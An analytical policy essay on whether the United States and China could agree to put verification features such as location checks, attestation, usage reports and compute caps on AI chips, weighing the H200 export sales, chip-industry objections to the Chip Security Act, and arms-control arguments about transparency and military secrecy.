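The proposal built on a 2025 exception that let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100s, or their equivalent, each year without a licence. Burga would have cut the limit to 200 in countries that were less trusted or suspected of helping smugglers. Companies there could still import up to 1,700 if the chips had a new "High Security" certificate. To earn it, the chipmaker would have to show either that BIS could regularly check that the chip had not moved to a barred country,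 or that the chip would become much less useful for work such as training large models. Tampering with either feature would have to be costly or easy to detect. BIS could accept location checks 60 days after publishing the rule and performance limits after ten months. It could revoke a certificate if someone found a way around the feature.

There is some precedent for this. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from ordinary export limits if the owner encrypted it to a high standard. According to Burga, all the major American cloud companies now offer storage that meets that standard. However, the plan for chips no longer has a legal basis, because the Commerce Department has since rescinded the wider rule that contained the exception it relied on.

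Burga also rules out using the approach for China or Russia, since a determined state could defeat the features. That warning is about American chips in Chinese hands, but it applies more strongly to Chinese chips, because Beijing could pressure both the company that designs them and the company that runs them.

The incentives would also change. Under Burga's plan, Nvidia would add the feature and gain the sales. In a bargain with China, Huawei would have to add the feature, while Alibaba or Tencent would receive the American chips and might buy fewer from Huawei. Beijing would have to impose both losses on Huawei, the company it relies on most for domestic chips, or compensate it.

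### The monitoring that Chinese scholars expect

In Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the Chinese scholars Yao Xu and Li Chenyao analysed a draft BIS rule that the press had disclosed that March, and described what they expected Washington to demand from chip buyers. The rule would have sorted buyers worldwide by how much computing power they wanted, with the lowest tier covering purchases of fewer than 1,000 GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip. The draft was not an offer to China, and Yao and Li expected officials to check whether a buyer's ultimate owner had links to China or other embargoed countries.

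In their view, even a small buyer would probably have to prove where its money came from and that it had been in business before October 2022. Washington might also require location verification for as long as the buyer used the chips. If a chip left its approved site, the buyer could lose its exemption, and companies that serviced the chip could face penalties.

Larger buyers would have to reveal more. For purchases above 1,000 chips, Yao and Li expected Washington to ask what the data centre was for, who rented its computing power and how the models were built. American officials might visit to inspect the servers and read their logs. The two scholars called this largely "one-way transparency". For projects above 200,000 chips, press reports said the buyer would have to invest in American AI and the buyer's government would have to give security assurances.

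The Commerce Department withdrew the draft within weeks, and the article is not a statement of Chinese policy. But the article shows how an offer of chips with monitoring attached might look from China. A payment would leave the objection to one-sided exposure in place, so the payment would have to be large enough to outweigh it.

Access to American chips has been enough of an incentive for some governments. Yao and Li report that the United Arab Emirates accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade. In 2025 Washington approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Neither country had a domestic chip supplier, as China has in Huawei.

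### The H20 and H200 sales

Washington has twice reopened sales of AI chips to China on special terms, but neither arrangement required governance features on Chinese chips. The sales are therefore evidence of how much Beijing wants American chips, but not of whether it would accept governance features on its own chips in return.

The United States banned exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. Beijing summoned Nvidia at the end of that month. Feingold reports in *US policy pivot on chip sales in China* that major American chip companies agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from China. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025, less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue. Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, said in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that large orders had "never materialized", and blamed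 geopolitics and growing competition in China.

President Trump then offered China a better chip. On 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee. The administration collected the fee through an import tariff, as CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explained. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the export rule required testing in an American laboratory, so the chips had to enter the United States on their way to China.

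The rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence with a review of each application. Its main conditions were these:

- Shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity away from American customers.
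- The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.
- The buyer could not pass model weights trained on the chips to a user it had not disclosed, unless BIS agreed.
- An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described this as a move from strict exclusion to managed access and questioned whether officials could enforce it. The conditions did not apply to Huawei's chips, but they did bind Chinese companies, and those that bought under licence accepted them, at least on paper.

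Washington was willing to sell China large numbers of AI chips. It cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in all, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the American think tank IAPS, estimated that the rule could allow at most about 890,000. It estimated that this number of chips would raise China's total processing power more than 250 per cent above its projected level for 2026, and that some of the benefit would reach military users because nobody could reliably control who used the chips.

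China bought far less. By July 2026, very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to a US trade official. Sales then picked up, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2 per cent of the $108 billion total revenue Nvidia (2026) had forecast for the quarter. In November, Kress, by then the interim chief executive, said without explaining why that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume.

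Beijing's own restrictions were already holding up deliveries. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, found that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The $2.4 billion sales figure cannot cover most of the waiting chips, because spreading it over all 600,000 would give a price of $4,000 each, far below the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues assumed for an H100.

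### What the sales suggest about price

Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

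The Chinese government wanted the chips less than companies such as Alibaba did. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models, but should give priority to Chinese processors for running them. Huawei would add governance features only if Beijing ordered it to, so a deal would depend on how much Beijing valued American chips. Strong demand from Alibaba would help only if it changed the government's mind.

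Beijing has an obvious reason to hold back, since every imported chip may replace one that a Chinese company could have sold. The American argument for the sales could also deter a government that wants to depend less on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that selling the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, and Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Yao and Li suspect that limited sales are a cheaper way to compete than a complete ban, because such sales could keep foreign chipmakers in the position of followers.

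Chip sales are also a weaker incentive for China because Washington can stop them again. Srabanti Chowdhury, a Stanford engineering professor whom Feingold interviewed, expected China to treat renewed sales as a "temporary opening" and to keep investing in its own industry. The H20 ban lasted only about three months, but it gave Chinese buyers reason to expect another.

Still, China seems to care what Washington offers. Its licensed purchases in the latest quarter were almost 50 times its H20 purchases a year earlier. Some of the increase probably came from a growing shortage of computing power, but the H200 is also much better than the H20. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington still withholds, cost more than three times as much as H200 servers on China's unofficial market. Beijing might concede more for Blackwells, but they would also give China more of the computing power that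 the deal was meant to limit.

Washington has not tried using H200 sales to bargain for governance features on Chinese chips. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the US trade representative said that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls. Beijing might treat a negotiated package differently from a sale with fees and conditions that Washington set alone. But it limited its H200 purchases even though it did not have to change any Chinese chips in return. Requiring attestation or usage reports from every Ascend chip would have made the deal less attractive to Beijing.

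Supporters of payment can reply that chips are the wrong thing to offer. A country that wants to make its own chips would probably value the technology for making them more, and Chowdhury names extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the finest circuits, and advanced packaging as the bottleneck technologies that China still cannot get. But offering lithography machines would give up some of the advantages of payment. The United States would need Dutch agreement to any sale by ASML, and machines already installed in a Chinese factory could keep producing chips after the deal collapsed, although they would need foreign parts and servicing.

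## The chip and cloud industry's objections

A reciprocal deal would put governance features on chips that American companies design, sell and own. None of those companies seems to have said publicly what it thinks of such a deal. They and their trade associations have instead argued about domestic mandates, above all the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. They were objecting to features that only American chips would carry and that would send results to American companies and officials. Some of their objections would be weaker if Huawei's chips carried the same features, though others would be stronger if Chinese officials could read the results.

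The industry has had little success in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Perlo's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that leaders needed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

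### A new point of attack

Nvidia set out its position in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. China's internet regulator had summoned the company over its H20 chip the week before, so Nvidia had to reassure both the Chinese and American governments. It published the post in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

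Nvidia argued in a post that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because it creates a single point of failure. Anyone who learned to operate it could disable every chip that had it. Nvidia listed medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the uses of its processors. A deal on AI would cover only powerful data-centre chips, which would exclude most of these examples, but a fault that shut down a large cloud company's data centres would still do great damage.

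The company's main precedent was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. The government would hold copies of the keys, and each message carried a "Law Enforcement Access Field" that let officials find the right one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users forge this field and so keep the encryption while locking the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* wrongly describes the flaw as one that let outsiders in through the backdoor. Blaze's discovery is better evidence that owners can defeat a monitoring feature than that hackers can exploit one. Clipper also failed commercially, since only one phone ever included it.

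Supporters of the bill reply that a location check has little in common with Clipper. The CAIS Action Fund points out that the check needs no new hardware, cannot read the customer's data, and would run over channels that Nvidia already uses to manage its chips. It also quotes Nvidia's statement that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors, but leaves out the word "optional", which Nvidia had put before "software features". An optional feature would be useless to a treaty partner because owners could switch it off.

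The security objection is therefore fairly weak against attestation and location checks, which only send signed messages, and much stronger against hardware that can stop a chip. Companies also have some reason to fear that verification will lead to enforcement. The Senate version of the bill would have officials study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, plans to go further next year with a bill that would prevent advanced chips from connecting without a valid licence.

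Under a reciprocal deal, Chinese experts would want to examine how Nvidia's attestation works before relying on it, and they might keep any flaws they found secret. American experts could do the same with Huawei's design, which might satisfy the two governments but would not protect Nvidia's customers. An open design would reduce the danger, because independent researchers could inspect it and might find and report the same flaws.

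### Lost customers abroad

The companies fear losing sales because foreign buyers will not trust chips that the US government can control. In September 2025, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association with 80 members, warned congressional leaders that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free", and that some buyers would prefer them even though American chips perform better (ITI, 2025).

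ITI's Mike Flynn told senators in June 2026 that allies already worry about American technology (Flynn 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). He cited a European Union proposal to assess whether Europe relies too much on foreign cloud services, which he attributed to fears of an American "kill switch". He called the allies' concerns unfounded, but they could still lead customers to buy less from American companies. Flynn also cited an estimate that about three-quarters of American chip companies' sales in 2023 were outside the United States. That figure covers all kinds of chips, and the share for AI chips may well be lower because American cloud companies buy so many of them.

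TechNet, another technology association, expects governments as well as customers to react. A country might see remote checks as giving Washington a permanent view into computers on its territory, even if the checks collected no user data. It could respond by restricting American hardware or requiring equipment under local control.

Some companies make the opposite prediction. In June 2026 six of them wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act. They argued that verified locations would give officials confidence to approve larger deals and would bring American chipmakers "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions". Perlo noted that the signatories, including GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, would probably benefit from the requirement. GeoComply already sells location checks to streaming and betting companies. It also co-wrote, with ASF, *Leveraging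 Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, which predicted that location verification would be the main method of monitoring under the bill. The letter shows that vendors want this business, but it is little evidence of what a buyer in Malaysia or Germany would do.

Neither side has offered much evidence about actual buyers. The H20 summons shows that a government can turn against a chip over features that its maker says it does not have, but China had other reasons to discourage imports. Nvidia does not seem to expect location checks to drive every customer away. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that non-US neoclouds must now use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service to prove where their chips are. But those buyers may have few alternatives while advanced chips are scarce, and they might leave once Chinese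 suppliers can meet their needs.

Reciprocity would answer part of this objection, because ITI's argument depends on a difference between American and Chinese products that the deal would remove. If Huawei's chips also had to report their location, Huawei could no longer advertise them as free of tracking. This would work only if the deal covered the chips China exports as well as those it uses at home, and if chipmakers in countries outside the deal could not supply untracked chips instead.

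A European buyer worried about an American kill switch would not be reassured if Huawei's chips had the same features. It might buy from neither country, or pay more for a European chip. A joint body that held the results and had to approve any firmware change might reassure it more than matching rules would.

### Customers' confidential work

The industry objects more strongly to usage reports, which would reveal something about what customers do with their chips, than to location checks, which reveal where the chips are. The version of the Chip Security Act before the House committee in March 2026 raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Flynn wrote that even hinting at a duty to report customers' tasks to the US government would deepen the privacy fears of friendly governments and companies.

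Supporters of the bill have replied to these objections. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* argues that officials can confirm a chip's location without watching what its user does. The CAIS Action Fund adds that operators already record each chip's power use and temperature, data that could reveal when a company is training a model. It also points out that, under the bill, companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of smuggling or tampering.

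That second safeguard would not work in a deal with China. Washington would be unlikely to accept an arrangement in which Huawei kept the records of Chinese data centres and reported problems only to Beijing, and China would be unlikely to accept one in which Google did the same for its data centres and reported only to Washington. Some information would have to reach the other government, or a joint body in which it had a say.

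Suppose an AI developer rents 10,000 H100s from a cloud company and trains a model on them day and night for 90 days. The cloud company's report would show 21.6 million chip-hours of use. Even without the developer's name, a rival who knew which companies rented clusters of that size could probably guess whose model it was and when it would be ready. Reports over several years would show how fast the developer's spending on training was growing. Foreign customers would be exposed too. A German carmaker that rented chips from Amazon might find its usage in a report that both Washington and Beijing could read.

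Reciprocity makes the confidentiality objection stronger. American companies would learn about their Chinese rivals in return only if their government shared the Chinese reports with them, and Beijing would then presumably share the American reports with Alibaba and Huawei. A joint body could keep the reports from companies on both sides, but each company would have to trust the other government's staff on that body not to leak them.

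Reports could also disclose less. The guarantee processors described earlier could confirm that no run exceeded an agreed limit and reveal little else, but nobody has built them at scale. Cloud companies could provide their own statements now, but a distrustful partner would have to take their word for it. Until better hardware exists, each side must choose between weak evidence and reports that reveal more than its companies want.

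### Whether the technology works

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the Chip Security Act in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* of 3 March 2026. The association's president, John Neuffer, said it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and called the features complex and costly.

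Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view in an interview with MIT Technology Review, published on 12 November 2026. He said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could carry out the bill's location requirements. Whenever technical safeguards came up, he said, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but they "never put anything in writing". According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm or comment. The claim therefore rests on the memory of one lawmaker, who wants the bill to pass.

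Other evidence supports him, at least on location. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having said earlier that software for location verification was "technically feasible to develop". Two people cited by Reuters in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* said that Google already tracks its own AI chips, and others in its data centres, for security purposes. Google did not comment. The requirement that Nvidia now places on non-US neoclouds is even harder to reconcile with SIA's claim that such checks may be infeasible.

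The industry also argued that chip smuggling was too small a problem to justify a mandate. In October 2026 Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that diversion of its products was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing China already had. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. His admission weakens the case against anti-smuggling rules, but it matters less for a deal with Beijing, which would also cover China's legal and domestic chips.

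The best technical criticism is that chip owners can cheat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that they can easily fake a location reported by the chip itself. A location measured by timing a signal is harder to fake, but it cannot show whether a server in Singapore is working for Google or for a Chinese shell company. FAI, which supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, and that such hardware would probably need much more research. It argues that software is still good enough against smugglers, who would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips to supply a large data centre.

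That argument does not carry over to a treaty. A smuggler has to defeat Nvidia's checks without Nvidia's help, but a government that wanted to cheat could order its own chipmaker to help and let its engineers work on the problem for years. Even if Foster's account is completely accurate, it concerns location checks on exported chips. It does not show that Nvidia could build a usage counter the Chinese government would trust, or that Huawei could build one the US government would trust.

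TechNet raised the more practical difficulty that many secure data centres have limited internet connections or none. The Chip Security Act would let owners of these sites use other methods, such as on-site audits or a certificate from an American company that controls the chips. In a reciprocal deal, China would be unlikely to accept an American company's certificate. The alternative would be an audit by inspectors Beijing trusts, so foreign visits would be most necessary at the most secretive sites.

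ITI and TechNet both asked for technical work before legislation, and ITI's 2025 letter supported a government study of location verification. The CAIS Action Fund called such requests a delaying tactic, because the industry opposed deployment while citing the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. Congress has partly accommodated the industry. An amendment on the House Rules Committee (2026) website would require officials to consult outside specialists, make sure the mechanisms work at scale, and report to Congress within 210 days. A trial on a few thousand chips in each country would be a better test for a deal, particularly if each government hired experts to try to defeat the other's features.

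### Cost and performance

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that new features would need extra components, draw more power and take up some of a chip's processing time, but it gave no figures. For the lightest features, the cost looks small. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only location scheme would cost less than $1 million over several years, or less than $10 per chip if spread across 100,000 chips.

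A feature that slowed chips down would cost far more. If it cut the performance of a cluster of 10,000 H100s by 1 per cent, the owner would lose the equivalent of 100 chips, worth $3 million at the $30,000 per chip used earlier, and a 90-day training run would take almost 91 days. Companies would probably tolerate that. If it cut performance by 10 per cent, the owner would lose $30 million worth of computing and the run would take 100 days. Nobody has published a measured figure for the heavier designs, so neither the industry nor supporters of the features can show whether the slowdown would be serious.

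Chip companies would also have to redesign their products. Ansari's survey found that adding security circuits to a chip could take years. Engineers doing that work would not be working on faster chips, so a mandate on American chips alone would give Huawei time to gain on American companies. Under a reciprocal deal, Huawei would have to do similar work, so neither side would gain much on the other. The companies would still have the expense of the redesign, and they might ask their governments to pay for it.

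### Caps on computing

A compute cap is the obligation most likely to reduce sales. The bills ITI opposed in a 2025 letter included proposals to "control chips' computing power." Flynn argued that chip companies put significant revenue from foreign sales back into the United States, so lower sales would eventually reduce research there.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule is the one attempt the industry has seen to limit chip quantities directly. It severely restricted exports to most countries outside a small group of close allies and aimed to keep at least half of American companies' AI-related chip production for domestic users. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* reports that officials cited the harm it might do to American chipmakers and to innovation. A cap agreed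 with China would face the same complaint, and it could also limit how many chips American companies buy for use at home, which the diffusion rule did not.

How much a cap would cost the industry depends on its type. If a limit on total holdings froze the American fleet at the equivalent of 4 million H100s, and owners retired a fifth of that computing power each year, chipmakers could sell only the equivalent of 800,000 H100s a year, all as replacements. New chips are more powerful than the ones they replace, so the number of chips sold would fall over time. A limit on the size of training runs would cost the industry less, because companies could still buy chips to run models for customers.

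China's acceptance of the same limits would do little to reassure chipmakers. A cap on China's stock of AI chips would stop Huawei from overtaking Nvidia, but Nvidia would still lose the orders that American customers could no longer place. If the cap covered all chips in China, whoever made them, it would also limit Nvidia's sales there.

### Chip sellers and cloud companies

The trade associations present these objections as the industry's common view, but their members would lose different things. Nvidia and AMD make most of their money by selling chips, so they have the most to fear from distrustful buyers and from caps. The large cloud companies rent out computing and train their own models, so usage reports would expose their customers and their research. Chinese advertising of tracking-free chips would matter less to a company such as Google, which installs most of its TPUs in its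 own data centres.

AMD has said little about governance features under its own name. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that AMD joined Nvidia in lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. That fits AMD's interests as a seller, but the lobbying was about China export rules in general and does not show what AMD thinks of attestation or usage reporting.

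Cloud companies have already disagreed with Nvidia over another bill, the proposed GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders for advanced processors before foreign ones. Microsoft backed it publicly and officials at Amazon's cloud business backed it privately, while Google and Meta took no position, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*, which relayed another outlet's report. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) gave a commercial reason for their support. The bill would have let "trusted entities" export chips without a government licence, making it easier for the cloud companies to equip data centres abroad. Nvidia lobbied heavily against the bill, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to congressional leaders to express serious concerns.

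The split is harder to see on the Chip Security Act. When ITI asked Congress to drop the bill in September 2026, it said its members, which include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, broadly agreed. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which supports the bill, was leaving ITI over the issue. An association's consensus also does not commit each member. ITI's 2025 letter said that it gave the members' collective opinion, not any one company's position.

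A hyperscaler such as Google might object less to attestation than to usage reporting under a reciprocal deal. Google already verifies the condition of its chips and reportedly tracks where they are, so it could probably supply attestation and rough location at little extra cost. It would give up much more by reporting usage, because its TPUs train its own models as well as its customers'. Washington might persuade some cloud companies with an incentive like the one in the GAIN AI Act, such as licence-free exports for data centres that carry the agreed features. That could compensate for the inconvenience of attestation, but it would not stop usage reports from revealing a company's training schedule to Beijing.

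## The national-security objections

The chip companies' objections are mostly about their customers and products. Officials and security analysts worry more about what China could do with the features. They argue that the leading country would give up more than its rival, that reports would expose military secrets, that China could use the hardware to disable American chips, and that China would hide chips while the United States complied. Most of them were talking about cooperation on AI or about arms control in general, and few have applied these arguments to governance features on American chips.

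### What the leader would give up

President Trump has repeatedly argued that the United States should protect its lead in AI. On 13 September 2026 he told reporters that he wanted to keep it because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). After hosting Xi Jinping later that month, he said he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

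Three days later Trump said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument against domestic rules, warning that with heavy regulation "we'll lose the race to China".

These remarks rest on three premises: that the United States is ahead in AI, that the country that stays ahead will gain a large and lasting advantage, and that matching rules would slow the leader down or reveal how it leads, while the follower has less to lose either way. If all three are true, the United States should refuse matching rules even if China would keep every promise.

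The third premise is true of only some obligations. Attestation and rough location checks would not slow American developers or reveal how they train their models. Usage reports would reveal the scale and timing of their work, and a compute cap would hurt the leader most, because it would rule out training runs that only the leader could carry out. How much the United States would lose under a cap depends on how far ahead it is in computing power.

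The second premise depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. Trump has called fears that AI threatens humanity a "hoax", so he sees little danger to weigh against the advantage. Someone who thinks the leading company might lose control of its system would value the lead less and be more willing to give up part of it for limits on both countries. Better chip security would not settle this disagreement, because it is about AI risk.

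The US lead is also an obstacle on the Chinese side. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring about a mutual deal. If he is right, Beijing would reject a deal that satisfied Trump by preserving the full US lead.

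Aarne and Petrie (2025) look for a way around this in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion to the design report on flexHEG, the sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor described earlier. They distinguish two kinds of promise a leading country could make. It could promise to preserve the balance of power, for example by capping its computing or sharing its best models. Or it could keep its lead and promise only that its AI would not threaten other countries' security, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

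The narrower promise would require the United States to give up much less, and Aarne and Petrie expect a leading country to prefer it strongly. But they also expect a lagging country to worry that it would be too far behind to respond by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared. The narrower promise would also be harder to verify. Inspectors can check a limit on training runs by looking at data centres, but to check that nobody is developing any technology that could defeat a nuclear deterrent, they might have to monitor a country's entire research system. So although the narrower promise would protect more of the American lead, it could require the United States to reveal more of its secrets.

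### Military secrets

To prove it is keeping a deal, the United States would have to tell China something about where its chips are and what they do. That information could help China choose targets, judge American military strength or learn of a secret project. An acceptable deal is possible only if the United States can share enough information to convince China without endangering American security.

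This problem is the transparency-security trade-off introduced earlier, which Coe and Vaynman analyse in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). The Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, lists other military capabilities and targets among the things monitoring could reveal.

Coe and Vaynman model two states. One of them can secretly build up its arms. The other watches, and can respond by attacking or by arming in turn. If the first state stays closed, the watcher relies on its own intelligence and has some probability of detecting the build-up. If the first state opens itself to monitoring, that probability, τ, rises. A deal then has to meet two conditions:

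- Detection must be likely enough that cheating does not pay. This sets a minimum, τ_min.
- Monitoring must not reveal so much that the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. This sets a maximum, τ_max.

A deal with inspections is possible only if

τ_min ≤ τ_max.

Suppose a state would cheat unless it faced at least an 80 per cent chance of detection, but inspections good enough to give a 70 per cent chance would already expose it to attack. The two sides could not then agree on any level of inspection. The minimum chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises when cheating would succeed faster or bring a larger advantage. The maximum the inspected state can safely allow falls when its other secrets are in the same place as whatever the inspectors need to see. If the other side's own intelligence already provides the minimum, the two sides can make a deal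 without inspections.

In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is the theoretical case for hardware that proves compliance and discloses nothing else.

The trade-off has often been severe. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers' most successful agreement of that period limited only the building of large warships, which spies could count without the help of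 inspectors.

AI chips resemble both the easy and the hard cases of arms control. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear bomb material, which has to be made in a few large, distinctive plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases. Counting the chips in large data centres is like checking the plants. Finding out what the chips compute is more like searching the bases, because the same hardware can do civilian or military work.

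### A data centre with two kinds of user

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to endanger an open country less than a closed one. Inspectors have fewer secrets to find where civilian companies own the relevant sites and a free press reports on public affairs, so inspections should endanger the United States less than China. The exception is an American data centre that serves both companies and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the underlying dilemma for states, which want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

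Imagine a data centre with 50,000 chips, of which commercial customers use 45,000 and a defence agency uses 5,000. Each obligation would tell China something different about the agency's part:

- **Location checks** would confirm which building holds the chips. Large data centres are hard to hide anyway, but China might not have known that this one mattered to the military.
- **Attestation** would identify the firmware version. An attacker who knew of a flaw in that version would learn that the chips still had it.
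- **Usage reports** would show when the agency's chips became unusually busy, perhaps before a military operation.
- **On-site inspection** would let visitors see the power supply, the cooling equipment and the guards, which would help someone planning sabotage or a missile strike.

The simplest reply is to exempt the agency's chips. Washington has insisted in earlier agreements on a national-security exclusion, which lets a state keep inspectors away from sites or information it considers vital. The exclusion would protect less than it seems to if the agency shared a building with commercial users. Inspectors who knew that the site held 50,000 chips and could check 45,000 would know that the other 5,000 were military. If they also had power readings for the whole building, they could subtract the commercial share and estimate how hard the military chips were working. To prevent this, the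 agency would probably need its own building.

Excluding sites from inspection would also let a country hide work there. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s completed a training run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the agency's 5,000 chips were H100s running at the same rate, they could complete the same run in 180 days without any inspector knowing. China would have an equal right to exclude its military sites, and Washington could not check how many chips China moved into them. The parties could cap the number of excluded chips, but they would then have to count chips at the sites they had agreed not to inspect.

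Aarne and Petrie suggest that military data centres could instead have no connection to outside networks and release nothing except short signed statements that the work inside had complied with the rules. The guarantee processors would produce these statements.

This is the closest proposal to the perfect monitoring in Coe and Vaynman's model, but it has two gaps. First, a signed statement covers only the chips that produce it, so a military could keep ordinary chips in the next room. Second, Aarne and Petrie do not expect the sealed enclosures, at least at first, to withstand an owner with unrestricted access. Inspectors would therefore need to examine a random selection of devices for tampering, which would again mean letting them into the building. The military could instead send the selected devices to a neutral laboratory, if it was sure that nothing secret remained in their memory.

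For now, the two governments seem more comfortable with military promises that nobody checks. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Aarne and Petrie discuss fitting drones with guarantee processors to prove compliance with such a rule, but they call the idea quite speculative. They do not know how a state could prove compliance without revealing the drone's configuration, or how to stop the state from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war began.

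### Hardware that could disable American chips

China would trust reports from American chips only if it helped design, approve or update the hardware that produced the reports. If that hardware could block forbidden work, it could also block permitted work. American companies and the armed forces would depend on the same chips, so a deal could give China a way to shut down American computing in a crisis.

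Nvidia made a similar argument about kill switches in general. Some of the clearest warnings about hardware shared between rivals come from researchers who want to build it. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the guarantee processor for another bloc's chips, it could plant flaws in the licensing system and use them to restrict those chips.

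Shutdown could even be an intended function. One of Aarne and Petrie's options for preserving the balance of power would let each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing by refusing to renew operating licences. They do not expect either bloc to do this regularly. The power would be meant to give the lagging country leverage to make the leader slow down or share technology, which Trump wants to avoid.

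#### Open designs

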